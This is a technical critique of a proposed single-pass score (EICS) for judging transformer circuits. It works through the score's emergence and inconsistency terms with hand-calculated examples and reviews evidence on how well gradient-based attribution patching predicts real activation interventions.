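The proxy also avoids one of the Squeezer's failures. A direction in which the function is flat adds ½ ln 1 = 0 nats to the proxy, whereas it would make ln |det J| minus infinity. An inactive ReLU unit therefore has a proxy of zero.

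However, a single input can be very unrepresentative. For a tanh unit with inputs between −10 and 10, the Jacobian term averages −8.70 nats, but it is 0 at an input of 0, −4.62 at 3, and −18.61 at 10. A score meant to describe the current input needs to vary in this way, but this also means the proxy can't stand in for the component's EI over its whole range.

### The emergence term

The score uses the proxy to compare the whole circuit with its parts. Let J_C be the Jacobian from the circuit's inputs to its outputs, and J_v the Jacobian of a single node v. The emergence term starts from

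max(0, EI_α(J_C) − Σ EI_α(J_v))

where the sum runs over all nodes. Krasnovsky replaces negative differences with zero and then normalises the result. Without normalisation, circuits with wider activations would tend to have larger values.

Take a circuit of two units in a row, each multiplying its input by 10, with α = 0.01. The whole circuit multiplies its input by 100, so its proxy is ½ ln(1 + 0.01 × 100²) ≈ 2.31 nats. Each unit alone has a proxy of ½ ln(1 + 0.01 × 10²) ≈ 0.35 nats. Subtracting both units' proxies from the whole circuit's leaves about 1.61 nats before normalisation. If each unit only copied its input, the circuit and each unit would have the same proxy, 0.005 nats. The same subtraction would then give −0.005, which becomes zero.

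The emergence term uses the proxy of the whole circuit in place of Hoel's coarse description, and the sum over separate nodes in place of the detailed one. The sum ignores how the nodes are connected, so it isn't the EI of any detailed description of the circuit. A positive difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit shows causal emergence in Hoel's sense.

### The inconsistency term

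The other half of the score comes from sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics that studies whether local pieces of data fit together. A cellular sheaf on a graph assigns a space of possible values to each node and each edge. Linear maps connect the space of each node to the spaces of its edges. An edge is consistent if the values at its two ends map to the same point. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026), a separate application of sheaves to transformers, gives the standard measure of disagreement on an edge e from u to v:

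(δx)ₑ = Fᵥ(xᵥ) − Fᵤ(xᵤ)

Here xᵤ and xᵥ are the values at the two nodes, and Fᵤ and Fᵥ are the maps into the space of the edge. In Krasnovsky's circuits, the values are activations. The edge's Jacobian, Jₑ, turns the earlier activation into a linear prediction of the later one, so the disagreement becomes

aᵥ − Jₑaᵤ

If this is zero on every edge, the activations form a global section, a set of values that is consistent throughout the graph.

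A node can work correctly and still have a nonzero value. For example, if a node computes the product and sum of 2 and 3, its activation is (6, 5), but multiplying its Jacobian by (2, 3) gives (12, 5). The prediction is right for the sum but off by 6 for the product. The Jacobian describes how outputs change, and it predicts the outputs themselves only if the function is proportional to its inputs along the line from zero. A constant bias has a similar effect. If a linear node adds 1 to its output, the prediction is off by 1.

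Nodes with several inputs cause another problem. If a node adds the values of two earlier nodes, 2 and 3, its activation is 5, but the separate edges predict 2 and 3. Most components of a transformer have several inputs, because each one reads a running total of what many earlier components have written. Krasnovsky cautioned in his earlier paper that a joint dependence on several nodes does not translate directly into separate maps for individual edges.

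Some disagreement is therefore normal, and the amount depends on the circuit. To interpret the inconsistency on one input, a researcher would need to know its usual value on inputs the circuit handles correctly.

The inconsistency term measures how far the activations on the current input are from their linear predictions. It differs from the sheaf's cohomology, H¹, which concerns patterns of disagreement across the edges that no choice of node values could produce. In a circuit that forms a simple chain, H¹ is 0 because choosing one activation after another can produce any pattern, but the inconsistency term can still be large.

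The size of the misses depends on the units used for the activations, so units ten times smaller would make every miss ten times larger. Krasnovsky therefore normalises this term too and presents the whole score as dimensionless.

### The final ratio

EICS is a ratio, with the emergence term in the numerator and the inconsistency term in the denominator. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store the activations of the circuit's nodes.
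2. Use the slopes at those activations to estimate the Gaussian proxy for each node and for the circuit as a whole.
3. Subtract the sum over the nodes from the proxy of the whole circuit, replace a negative result with zero, and normalise it.
4. Compare each edge's linear prediction with the next activation, and normalise the misses.
5. Combine the two terms into the ratio.

A high score requires both a positive emergence term and edges that fit their predictions reasonably well. If the emergence term is zero, the score is zero however well the edges fit, so it can't distinguish a circuit with consistent activations from one with badly inconsistent activations.

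Changing α changes the numerator but not the edge predictions, which contain no noise. Scores from different inputs or studies are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same α.

### What "single pass" means

The calculation needs only the current prompt as input, but it takes more computation than one forward pass because the researcher also has to calculate the slopes. Krasnovsky gives guidance on this extra computation and distinguishes a fast mode from an exact one.

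*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) uses the term "single pass" in a similar way. The paper describes a detector of hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact, and defines "single pass" as one forward run for each generated token with no additional generated text. EICS fits that definition because it works from the stored state of a run that the model performs anyway. The paper reports the additional arithmetic, memory and delay separately, which would be sensible for EICS as well.

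Computing an exact Jacobian takes a lot of compute when the activation is large. An activation with 4,096 numbers requires 4,096 Jacobian-vector products. With 200 products, a researcher can explore at most 200 directions. That may be enough if only a hundred or so directions have much effect on the output, because the others contribute almost nothing to the proxy. If thousands of directions matter, the researcher has to estimate their combined contribution.

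The compute needed for each product depends on how much of the network it covers. A product through an entire network generally takes at least as much compute as another forward pass, while a product through a single node takes far less. J_C can therefore require a lot of compute if the circuit's first and last nodes are many layers apart.

Testing a circuit with real interventions requires running the model many times. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), each intervention on GPT-2 Small takes a full forward pass. The paper estimated how much of the model's normal behaviour several versions of the Mary-and-John circuit recover, and all of them had average scores between 0.96 and 0.97. Such a test directly measures the effects of large changes to the activations, while EICS only extrapolates them from slopes. But a circuit with a high average score could still fail on some sentences,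 and EICS would have to detect those failures.

### The evidence so far

Krasnovsky checked the score on a synthetic circuit with six nodes. He proposed a test on factual questions but did not run it, and in the first version of the paper he deferred validation on language models. A journal version appeared online in December 2025 in the *Russian Digital Libraries Journal*. Its abstract no longer mentions this deferral, but the only analysis it mentions is of a toy example.

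Testing the score on a synthetic circuit can reveal mistakes in the formula and show how its terms respond to known changes, but it can't show that high scores go with correct answers in a trained model. A coherent circuit may also give a wrong answer. If a model learned a false claim during training, the circuit that recalls it could work as smoothly as it does for a true one.

A test on factual questions would need to compare the score with simpler signals. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) lists two common ones that need only a single pass. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's words were under the model, and length-normalised entropy measures the model's average uncertainty per word. The paper also cites a finding that answer length alone predicts hallucinations surprisingly well, so a correlation between EICS and errors would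 be convincing only if it held among answers of similar length.

EICS would also compete with methods that use the model's internals. According to *TriLens* (2026), most detectors with access to these internals train on activations from a single forward pass. TriLens converts the activations at three places in each layer into predictions of the next word and records how uncertain each prediction is. A model with 32 layers therefore yields 96 numbers, which a small classifier uses to recognise hallucinations. The classifier needs examples with known answers. Computing EICS requires no such examples, but it requires a known circuit for the task, and researchers have found circuits for only a small share of what language models do.

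Other methods have the model answer the same question several times. To calculate semantic entropy, for example, researchers group the answers by meaning and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* says such methods need five or more forward passes. EICS would use less computation only if calculating the slopes took less than running the additional passes.

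### Which circuit to score

At least one later paper, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026), mentions the score in one sentence as earlier work on uncertainty in circuits, but does not use it. *CIRCUS* studies a different kind of uncertainty, about which components belong to the circuit. Researchers have to decide this before they can calculate EICS.

Parekh starts from an attribution graph, a map of the direct effects that a model's learned features have on one another for one prompt. Researchers normally remove the weaker nodes and edges, and the result depends on the thresholds they choose. He pruned each graph with nine combinations of thresholds, using 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B, two small language models. On average, two versions of a circuit shared only about a third of their combined edges. He chose combinations that prune different parts of the graph, so researchers who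 use similar thresholds would probably get more similar circuits.

He solves this by keeping only the edges that survive every combination. The resulting consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than all the versions combined. To test them, he copied the activations of a circuit's nodes from one prompt into another and measured how far the model's output moved towards the first prompt's answer. Over 20 prompts, copying the consensus nodes achieved 57% of the effect of copying all nodes from the combined versions, while copying the same number of random nodes achieved 20%. The consensus circuits therefore contain components that matter but leave out others that also contribute.

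Two versions of a circuit could have different EICS values for the same model and prompt. Each node adds a term to the sum that the emergence term subtracts, and each edge adds a prediction to the inconsistency term. A researcher could measure how much the score varies by calculating it for all nine versions and reporting the spread. Parekh's pruning adds only 0.19 seconds to building the graph, but the researcher would also have to estimate a separate J_C for each version.

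## What the emergence term responds to

EICS is zero unless the Gaussian proxy for the whole circuit exceeds the sum of the proxies for its nodes. Krasnovsky calls this excess "causal emergence". But in circuits small enough to work out by hand, either plain amplification or duplicate nodes can produce an excess, and the sign of the difference often depends on the noise scale α.

The calculations below apply Krasnovsky's formulas to simple circuits and do not appear in his published work. They assume that a node's Jacobian maps all of the node's inputs to its output, because *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* does not define the Jacobian more precisely.

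### Two scales, or a whole and its parts

In the 2013 theory, Hoel and his colleagues searched over coarser descriptions of one system, each covering the whole system. Krasnovsky followed them in his framework for cloud services and power grids, but in the paper on EICS he describes causal emergence as a macroscale description carrying more effective information than "parts". That paper cites Tononi and Sporns, a later paper on integrated information, and a rival theory of emergence, but none of Hoel's papers on emergence.

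Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) proposed that rival theory in *Reconciling emergences*. It does not require grouping states. In this theory, a feature of a system is emergent if it predicts something about the future that no single part predicts. For example, if a string of random bits tends to keep its parity, an even number of ones is usually followed by another even number. The parity predicts the next parity, although no individual bit predicts anything. Their practical test for emergence is Ψ, the whole-minus-parts measure that Sas and colleagues later corrected.

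Some measures of integration have the same form. For two parts with present states X₁ and X₂ and next states Y₁ and Y₂, *Beyond integrated information* (2019) gives

Φ = I(X₁, X₂; Y₁, Y₂) − I(X₁; Y₁) − I(X₂; Y₂)

The emergence term in EICS resembles this formula much more than it resembles Hoel's difference between two scales. But X₁ and X₂ exist side by side, whereas a circuit's nodes can also be successive stages. If the same signal passes through ten stages, the sum over nodes includes it ten times.

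The result therefore depends on how the system is divided into nodes. Rosas and colleagues accept this for their own theory, in which emergence is always relative to a particular division into parts.

### Stages in a row

Two units in a row, each with a gain of 2, multiply their input by 4. At α = 1, the proxy is ½ ln 17 ≈ 1.42 nats for the whole chain and ½ ln 5 for each unit, or 1.61 nats in total. The whole chain's value is lower than the units' total, so the emergence term is zero. At α = 0.1, the proxy is 0.48 nats for the whole chain and 0.34 in total for the units, so the emergence term is positive.

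For two units with gains a and b, the difference is positive only if

1/a² + 1/b² < 1 − α

With two gains of 2, the left side is ½, so the difference changes sign at α = ½. The difference cannot be positive if both gains are √2 or less, or if α is 1 or more.

The last result also holds for linear blocks of any width. If the first block has Jacobian B and the second has Jacobian A, the chain has Jacobian AB. The singular values of each matrix are ordered from largest to smallest.

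1. The product of a matrix's k largest singular values is the most by which it can stretch a k-dimensional volume. Two matrices in succession cannot stretch a volume by more than the product of their maxima. So for every k, the product of the k largest singular values of AB is at most the corresponding product for A times the one for B. *Diagnosing Strong-to-Weak Symmetry Breaking via Wightman Correlators* (2024), a physics paper, includes a short proof.
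2. As a function of ln s, the expression ½ ln(1 + αs²) rises and curves upward. For any such function, the inequalities in step 1 imply an inequality between sums: ½ Σ ln(1 + αsᵢ(AB)²) ≤ ½ Σ ln(1 + αsᵢ(A)²sᵢ(B)²).
3. If α ≥ 1, then 1 + αa²b² ≤ (1 + αa²)(1 + αb²), because multiplying out the right side gives a term α²a²b², which is at least αa²b².
4. Applying step 3 to each pair of singular values shows that the proxy for AB is at most the proxy for A plus the proxy for B.

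For a longer chain, one can treat the first two blocks as a single block and repeat the argument.

Krasnovsky suggests setting α to 1 or choosing it to keep the proxy for the whole circuit within a target range. With α = 1, the emergence term is zero for every chain of linear blocks on every input. For example, the chain of two units with gains of 10 had an excess of 1.61 nats at α = 0.01, but at α = 1 the whole has 4.605 nats, which is less than the units' combined 4.615.

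For smaller α, the term rewards amplification and also depends on the scale of the intermediate activation. Doubling the first unit's gain and halving the second's leaves the chain's overall function unchanged. At α = 0.1, changing the gains from 2 and 2 to 4 and 1 raises the sum over the units from 0.34 to 0.53 nats. The value for the whole chain stays at 0.48 nats, so the emergence disappears. Krasnovsky normalises the term by dividing the excess by the proxy for the whole circuit. This makes the term a pure number, but it still depends on the scale of the intermediate activation.

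In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total that also carries earlier values forward unchanged, so the emergence term depends on which Jacobians include this direct path. Suppose the circuit's Jacobian includes it but the nodes' Jacobians cover only what the components write. If no component responds to its input, the circuit still copies its own input and has 0.35 nats of effective information per dimension at α = 1, while the nodes have zero. The normalised term is then almost 1, its maximum, even though the circuit only copies its input. If there are two nodes and both of their Jacobians also include the direct path, the term is zero. Krasnovsky lists numerical methods for handling these connections but does not specify which Jacobians should include them.

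### Duplicate units

The term can be positive even at α = 1 in circuits without successive stages. For example, suppose two units, each with a gain of 1, read the same input and add their outputs to the running total, which is not itself a node. Together they double the input, so the whole has ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.80 nats, while the units' separate values sum to 0.69. If the units instead read separate inputs and write to separate outputs, the whole and the sum are both 0.69 nats, so the emergence term is zero.

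| Circuit | Whole, α = 1 | Nodes, α = 1 | Difference, α = 1 | Difference, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units in a row, gain 2 each | 1.42 | 1.61 | −0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two identical units, outputs added | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Two units with separate inputs and outputs | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Two opposite units (gains 1 and −1), outputs added | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −0.10 |

More copies can raise the normalised term further. Ten identical units at α = 0.01 have a joint proxy of 0.35 nats, while their individual proxies sum to 0.05, which gives a normalised value of 0.86. Removing nine of the units would change only the size of the output.

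Redundancy has the opposite effect on the older measures. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) points out that duplicating a predictor lowers the whole-minus-sum value, because the sum then counts its information twice. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) interprets positive values as synergy and negative ones as redundancy, and gives an example in which one bit of synergy and one bit of redundancy cancel to zero. Rosas and colleagues saw the effect in a simulated flock of ten birds. When the birds did not avoid one another, they all circled a slowly moving centre. The centre predicted its own future well, but the information that the individual birds gave about that future added up to more, so Ψ was negative.

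*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) corrects Φ by adding redundancy back. EICS would need the opposite correction.

The reversal comes from the assumed noise. Adding two identical outputs doubles the signal, but the Gaussian formula uses the noise variance of one unit for the whole circuit. If each unit had independent noise, the noise variance would double as well. The whole would then have ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.55 nats, less than the 0.69 for the two units, and the emergence term would be zero.

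Redundancy is a source of causal emergence in Hoel's theory only when each copy has its own noise, which a coarse variable can then average out. In this example, the emergence term disappears as soon as the copies have their own noise.

### What the fast mode leaves out

Calculating the proxy exactly requires all the singular values of a Jacobian J, or the determinant of I + αJᵀJ. Krasnovsky's fast mode uses the approximation for small α instead, which is α/2 times the total gain, the sum of the squared singular values. The normalised term then becomes

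1 − (sum of the nodes' total gains) ÷ (total gain of the circuit)

with negative values replaced by zero. The noise scale cancels out. For the chain with two gains of 2, this gives 1 − 8/16 = 0.5, while the exact formula gives 0.30 at α = 0.1 and 0 at α = 1. The fast mode is therefore a poor substitute for the exact one unless α times the largest squared gain is well below 1. Krasnovsky states this condition but also recommends the fast mode for ranking inputs, where the two modes could produce different orders.

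The fast mode depends only on total gain, so it gives the same value to the earlier layer with separate outputs and the one with identical outputs. It does not measure degeneracy, the only property through which a deterministic network could show causal emergence in Hoel's original sense.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) uses a measure that reflects how the gain is spread over directions. It takes the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, divides them by their total so that they add up to 1, and calculates

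effective rank = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the resulting shares. The layer with separate outputs has shares of ½ and ½ and an effective rank of 2, while the layer with identical outputs has a rank of 1.

The paper averages JᵀJ over many inputs before calculating the rank, so the resulting rank does not describe a single forward pass. If a layer is sensitive to only one direction on half the inputs and only to another direction on the other half, the rank is 1 on every input but can be 2 for the average. A researcher could apply the same formula to the Jacobian from one pass and report the result next to the total gain.

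### The published toy circuit

*Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency* includes the script for its synthetic test. The test uses a circuit of six nodes, each holding 32 numbers. Nodes 1 and 2 feed node 3, which feeds nodes 4 and 5. Nodes 4 and 5 both feed node 6. Krasnovsky raised a noise scale, τ, from 0 to 2 and averaged the results over 100 random circuits. Both the emergence term and EICS fell as τ increased.

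The definition requires subtracting the proxies of the six nodes, but the script subtracts those of two branches, one running through nodes 1, 3, 4 and 6 and the other through 2, 3, 5 and 6. If the script used the circuit's full Jacobian and the sum over nodes, the emergence term would be zero at every noise level, because the script sets α to 1. Nodes 4 and 5 read the same input, so their joint proxy cannot exceed the sum of their separate ones. Treating them as one block turns the circuit into a chain, so the inequality above applies.

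The script's Jacobian for the whole circuit is also incomplete. Four paths lead from the two input nodes to node 6, but the script sums only the two it treats as branches. It also applies both to a single shared input, although the simulated activations start from two independent inputs.

At τ = 0, the branches are near duplicates because each weight matrix in the second branch is 0.9 times its counterpart in the first plus 0.1 times a random matrix. The positive emergence term therefore arises for the same reason as in the pair of identical units.

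As τ rises, the script mixes more random weights into two of the second branch's three matrices, until those two have nothing in common with the first branch. The table shows the effect on total gain, using expected values calculated from the script's settings.

| τ | Gain of the combined branches ÷ sum of their separate gains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.00 |

The noise does not affect the emergence term, since α stays at 1 throughout. Without the two lines that make the branches diverge, the emergence curve would be flat. Krasnovsky discloses this step in the caption of his figure. Elsewhere in the paper, he argues that noise should lower the proxy by lowering α, but the simulation does not test that argument. It confirms that the term falls when duplicate branches become different, which the formula already implies.

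### Inconsistency without noise

The inconsistency term, C, divides the total miss by the total size of the activations:

C = √(Σ ‖Jₑaᵤ − aᵥ‖²) ÷ √(Σ (‖aᵤ‖² + ‖aᵥ‖²))

Both sums run over the edges, from node u to node v. The score is the normalised emergence term divided by 1 + C.

According to the paper, C is zero exactly when the activations are consistent throughout the circuit. The earlier node that adds 2 and 3 works correctly and without noise, but its misses of 3 and 2 give C = √(13/63) ≈ 0.45. A unit that adds a bias of 1 to an input of 1 also has a C of about 0.45.

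More inputs make this worse. If a node adds m independent inputs of similar size, C is typically √((m − 1)/(m + 1)), which is 0.58 for two inputs and 0.90 for ten. Comparing the node's activation with the sum of all its edge predictions would solve this problem for linear nodes, but not the problem with biases.

The toy circuit has the same fault, because nodes 3 and 6 each add two inputs. Given the script's settings, C should be about 0.40 at τ = 0 and 0.85 at τ = 2. The divisor 1 + C then rises from 1.40 to 1.85, which lowers the score by only about a quarter. The rest of the decline comes from the diverging branches. If no edge has a gain above 1, C cannot exceed √2, so inconsistency can reduce the emergence term by at most 59%.

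The script also creates inconsistency by computing all the activations without noise and then adding random numbers to the recorded values, so the error at one node never reaches the next. In an ordinary forward pass of a real transformer, however, each activation is what the node computed from its inputs, apart from rounding, so a miss does not necessarily indicate a malfunction.

C can also be zero for a circuit that gives wrong answers. In a chain of ReLU units without biases, each output equals the local slope times the input, so every edge fits perfectly on every prompt.

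Krasnovsky suggests an optional variant that replaces the activations with the node values that minimise the total miss. As written, this variant always gives C = 0, because setting every node to zero removes all the misses.

### A useful signal under another name

These results do not rule out EICS as a warning signal, because a score can predict errors without measuring emergence. Several components of a circuit might push the output towards the same answer when the model has learned it, and towards different answers when it has not. A term that increases with duplication would then be higher for correct answers. The faults in C may also matter little when a researcher compares prompts on the same circuit, because the number of inputs to each node does not change.

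Krasnovsky's proposed test could show whether this happens. It compares questions that have verifiable answers with prompts designed to cause hallucinations, and it evaluates the two halves of the score separately and together. For comparison, he lists the model's word probabilities, the disagreement among several trained models, and the size of the answer sets produced by conformal prediction, a statistical method designed to include the correct answer at a chosen rate. He also includes two simpler measures of how well the activations at the ends of each edge match.

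The test should also include the circuit's total gain as a baseline. If total gain predicts errors equally well, subtracting the nodes does not improve the prediction. The researcher would have to fix α in advance too, since some circuits show emergence at one value and none at another. At α = 1, a circuit close to a linear chain would score zero on every prompt, so the score could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

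## How well local slopes predict the effects of interventions

Krasnovsky has not tested whether slopes from one forward pass of a language model can replace interventions across a component's whole range. But other researchers have measured how well gradients predict the effects of changing a transformer's activations, and how far an activation can move before the output changes.

### One unit at several inputs

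If a single unit computes tanh(5x) and an experimenter sets x uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the output always has the same sign as x, so the sign alone carries 1 bit (0.69 nats) of information about x. Reading the output in steps of 0.1 gives 2.8 bits. The Gaussian proxy has no single value for this unit, because the slope depends on x.

| Input x | Output | Slope | Proxy at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
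| 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.63 nats |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.10 | 0.84 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.009 nats |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0009 | 0.0000004 nats |

The proxy and EI still disagree when the same noise scale is applied to the whole range. At α = 1, the noise has the same variance as the interventions, 1/3. The outputs have a variance of 0.80, and a signal with that variance can carry at most ½ ln(1 + 0.80 × 3) ≈ 0.61 nats through this noise. Guessing the sign of x from the noisy output recovers about 0.40 nats, so EI lies between 0.40 and 0.61. The proxy at x = 0 is much too high because a slope of 5 implies outputs far outside −1 to 1. The average of the proxy over all x is 0.34 nats, which is too low.

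### Replacing activations

Activation patching is the standard way to intervene on a component of a transformer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as the sentence about Mary and John and a version with the names swapped. The researcher then reruns the first prompt, overwrites one component's activation with its value from the second, and measures how the output changes. If n and n′ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and L is a score such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", then

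effect = L(first prompt, do(n = n′)) − L(first prompt)

Testing each component takes a separate run of the model. According to *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimate = (n′ − n) · (gradient of L with respect to n)

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each component using two forward passes and one backward pass in total, with the backward pass computing the gradients. The gradient is the Jacobian of a function with a single output, so attribution patching relies on the same linear approximation as the Gaussian proxy.

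Attribution patching is an imperfect comparison for the proxy because it predicts the effect of one particular change, often a large one, while the proxy concerns small disturbances in every direction. Inaccurate predictions would show that local slopes don't predict the effects of realistic changes in activations, but the slopes could still be right for small enough disturbances.

### Saturation and cancellation

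Patching the tanh unit from x = 1 to x = −1 changes its output by −2, but the slope at x = 1 predicts a change of only −0.002. Kramár and colleagues found that saturation causes the same error in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in the text draws on the others. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, its slope is close to zero, and the estimate can miss an important component. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all positions takes less computation in total than two extra forward passes.

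When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, the estimate can fail even if each slope is nearly right. Suppose a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 11%, the estimate is almost zero. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. The Jacobian of a whole circuit, J_C, also adds up direct and indirect paths, so cancellation could distort the proxy too.

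### How closely the estimates agree

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of Mary-and-John sentences. They also tested their own method, relevance patching (RelP), which uses modified slopes. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the measured effects for five of the eight models they tested. The residual stream is the running total to which every component adds its output. MLPs are the blocks between attention layers that process each position separately.

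| Model | Residual stream: gradient / RelP | Attention: gradient / RelP | MLPs: gradient / RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

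Gradients predict the effects of interventions on attention outputs well in most of these models, but in GPT-2 Large they barely predict the effects of interventions on MLPs. Model size alone does not explain the differences, since Gemma2-2B has the highest correlation for MLPs and one of the lowest for the residual stream.

Agreement also varies between models that do similar jobs. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation between attribution patching and activation patching was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 in π0.5. Researchers therefore need to check slopes against actual interventions in each new model before relying on them.

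Even a high correlation would not show that the proxy is accurate, because the proxy depends on the size of the slopes. If every estimate were a tenth of the true effect, the correlation would be perfect, but the slopes would be ten times too small and the proxy would be much lower.

### Slopes with parts of the network frozen

RelP does better because it holds some parts of the network constant when computing slopes. Many language models use the activation function x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP holds the 0.88 constant and uses it as the slope, while the true slope is 1.09. RelP also holds constant the divisor in normalisation layers, which rescale an activation to a standard size.

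A frozen slope of this kind is the output divided by the input, so it gives the average slope between zero and the current input. For the tanh unit at x = 1 it would be 1.00, which correctly predicts the change of −2 when x becomes −1. But it would also predict that raising x from 1 to 1.01 raises the output by 0.01, when the output hardly changes. Frozen slopes can thus be better for large replacements and worse for small disturbances. Putting them into the Gaussian formula would not give a more accurate version of the same proxy.

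Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended this freezing to an entire language model. He fixed the normalisation divisors, the nonlinear factors in the activation functions and the attention weights at their values for one prompt. This leaves a set of matrices, which he calls the detached Jacobian. Multiplying them by the prompt's input vectors reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ at 32-bit precision. He demonstrated the method on models from several families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

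Golden cautions that the match holds only at the exact input, although the paper's title may suggest that a language model behaves linearly near each input. For the activation function above, raising x from 2 to 2.1 raises the output by 0.109. The ordinary slope predicts 0.109 and the frozen slope predicts 0.088, even though only the frozen slope reproduces the original output when multiplied by 2.

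The difference is starker for a normalisation layer, which divides an activation by its length, so making the activation 10% longer leaves the output unchanged. The ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts no change, while the detached Jacobian, which treats the divisor as fixed, predicts a 10% increase. The detached Jacobian describes how the input contributed to this output, so predicting the effect of a small intervention requires the ordinary one. Golden also found that the detached Jacobian has only a few large singular values, but this does not imply that few directions matter for interventions.

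### Errors from the rest of the network

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors in 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For the corrected version, they divided each change into five steps and recalculated the slope and curvature at each step.

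| Task | Change to the prompt | Gradient only | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John sentences | Names swapped | 15–22% | 3–18% |
| Comparing numbers | One random token | 7–44% | 7–23% |
| Recalling facts | One random token | 42–69% | 32–64% |

The five-step figures for the number-comparison task cover three of the four models. Errors are largest for factual recall, the kind of task on which Krasnovsky proposed to test EICS. The random tokens may be part of the reason, because they can change an activation more than a swapped name does.

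For factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, adding up the gradients over ten steps along the path between two activations reduced the error only from 52% to 41%. This is surprising because, for a smooth function, the sum approaches the exact effect as the steps get smaller. The output might change abruptly somewhere along the path, but a mismatch between the two measurements could also explain the remaining error.

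Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. This suggests that J_C, which can span many layers, is less reliable than the Jacobian of a single node. EICS takes the difference between proxies based on these two kinds of Jacobian, so their errors may not cancel.

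They also proposed a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the linear estimate. A high score means the estimate may be wrong. For the tanh unit patched from 1 to −1, the score is 10, a clear warning, but adding the curvature term only changes the estimate from −0.002 to −0.02, still far from the true change of −2. The score can also miss a large error because it is computed at a single point. Patching from 0 to 1 gives a score of 0, since the curve has no curvature at its centre, yet the slope predicts a change of 5 when the true change is 1.

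Estimates that get the sizes of effects wrong may still rank components in roughly the right order. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) with the largest effects. One head that ranked 7th by true effect ranked 27th in the estimates, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Researchers who only need a list of candidates can accept such errors because they can test the candidates directly afterwards, but EICS has no later step for direct testing.

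The errors also follow patterns. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that in GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error and a component's error tended to recur across prompts. Many errors on a single prompt also had the same sign, so the researchers measured a sample of components exactly and shifted the remaining estimates by the median error in that sample. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time verifying the largest estimates. For effects averaged over many factual prompts, corrections learned from other prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%. EICS needs a value for one prompt, so the 17% to 26% improvement is the relevant one.

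### Flat regions and sharp boundaries

The proxy's accuracy depends on how far an activation can move before its slopes change. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small towards random directions while keeping their length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves an activation by 68% of its own length. They called these flat regions plateaus, and found none around random activations drawn from a normal distribution instead of taken from a prompt.

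In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved activations gradually from one prompt's value to another's to find out what lies between plateaus. The output of a small Qwen2 model stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again as the activations moved from "The house at the end of the street was very" to "The house at the end of the street was in". It changed steadily between two similar prompts that differed only in using "mist" or "dust". Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. The output of untrained models changed almost linearly. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

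These plateaus resemble the flat ends of the tanh curve. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, calculated the Jacobians of the MLPs in GPT-2 Large along such a path. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobians was low on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundary. The square of this norm is the total gain that Krasnovsky's fast mode uses, so an MLP's proxy in that mode would be low in the middle of a plateau and high near its edge, even though the weights are the same.

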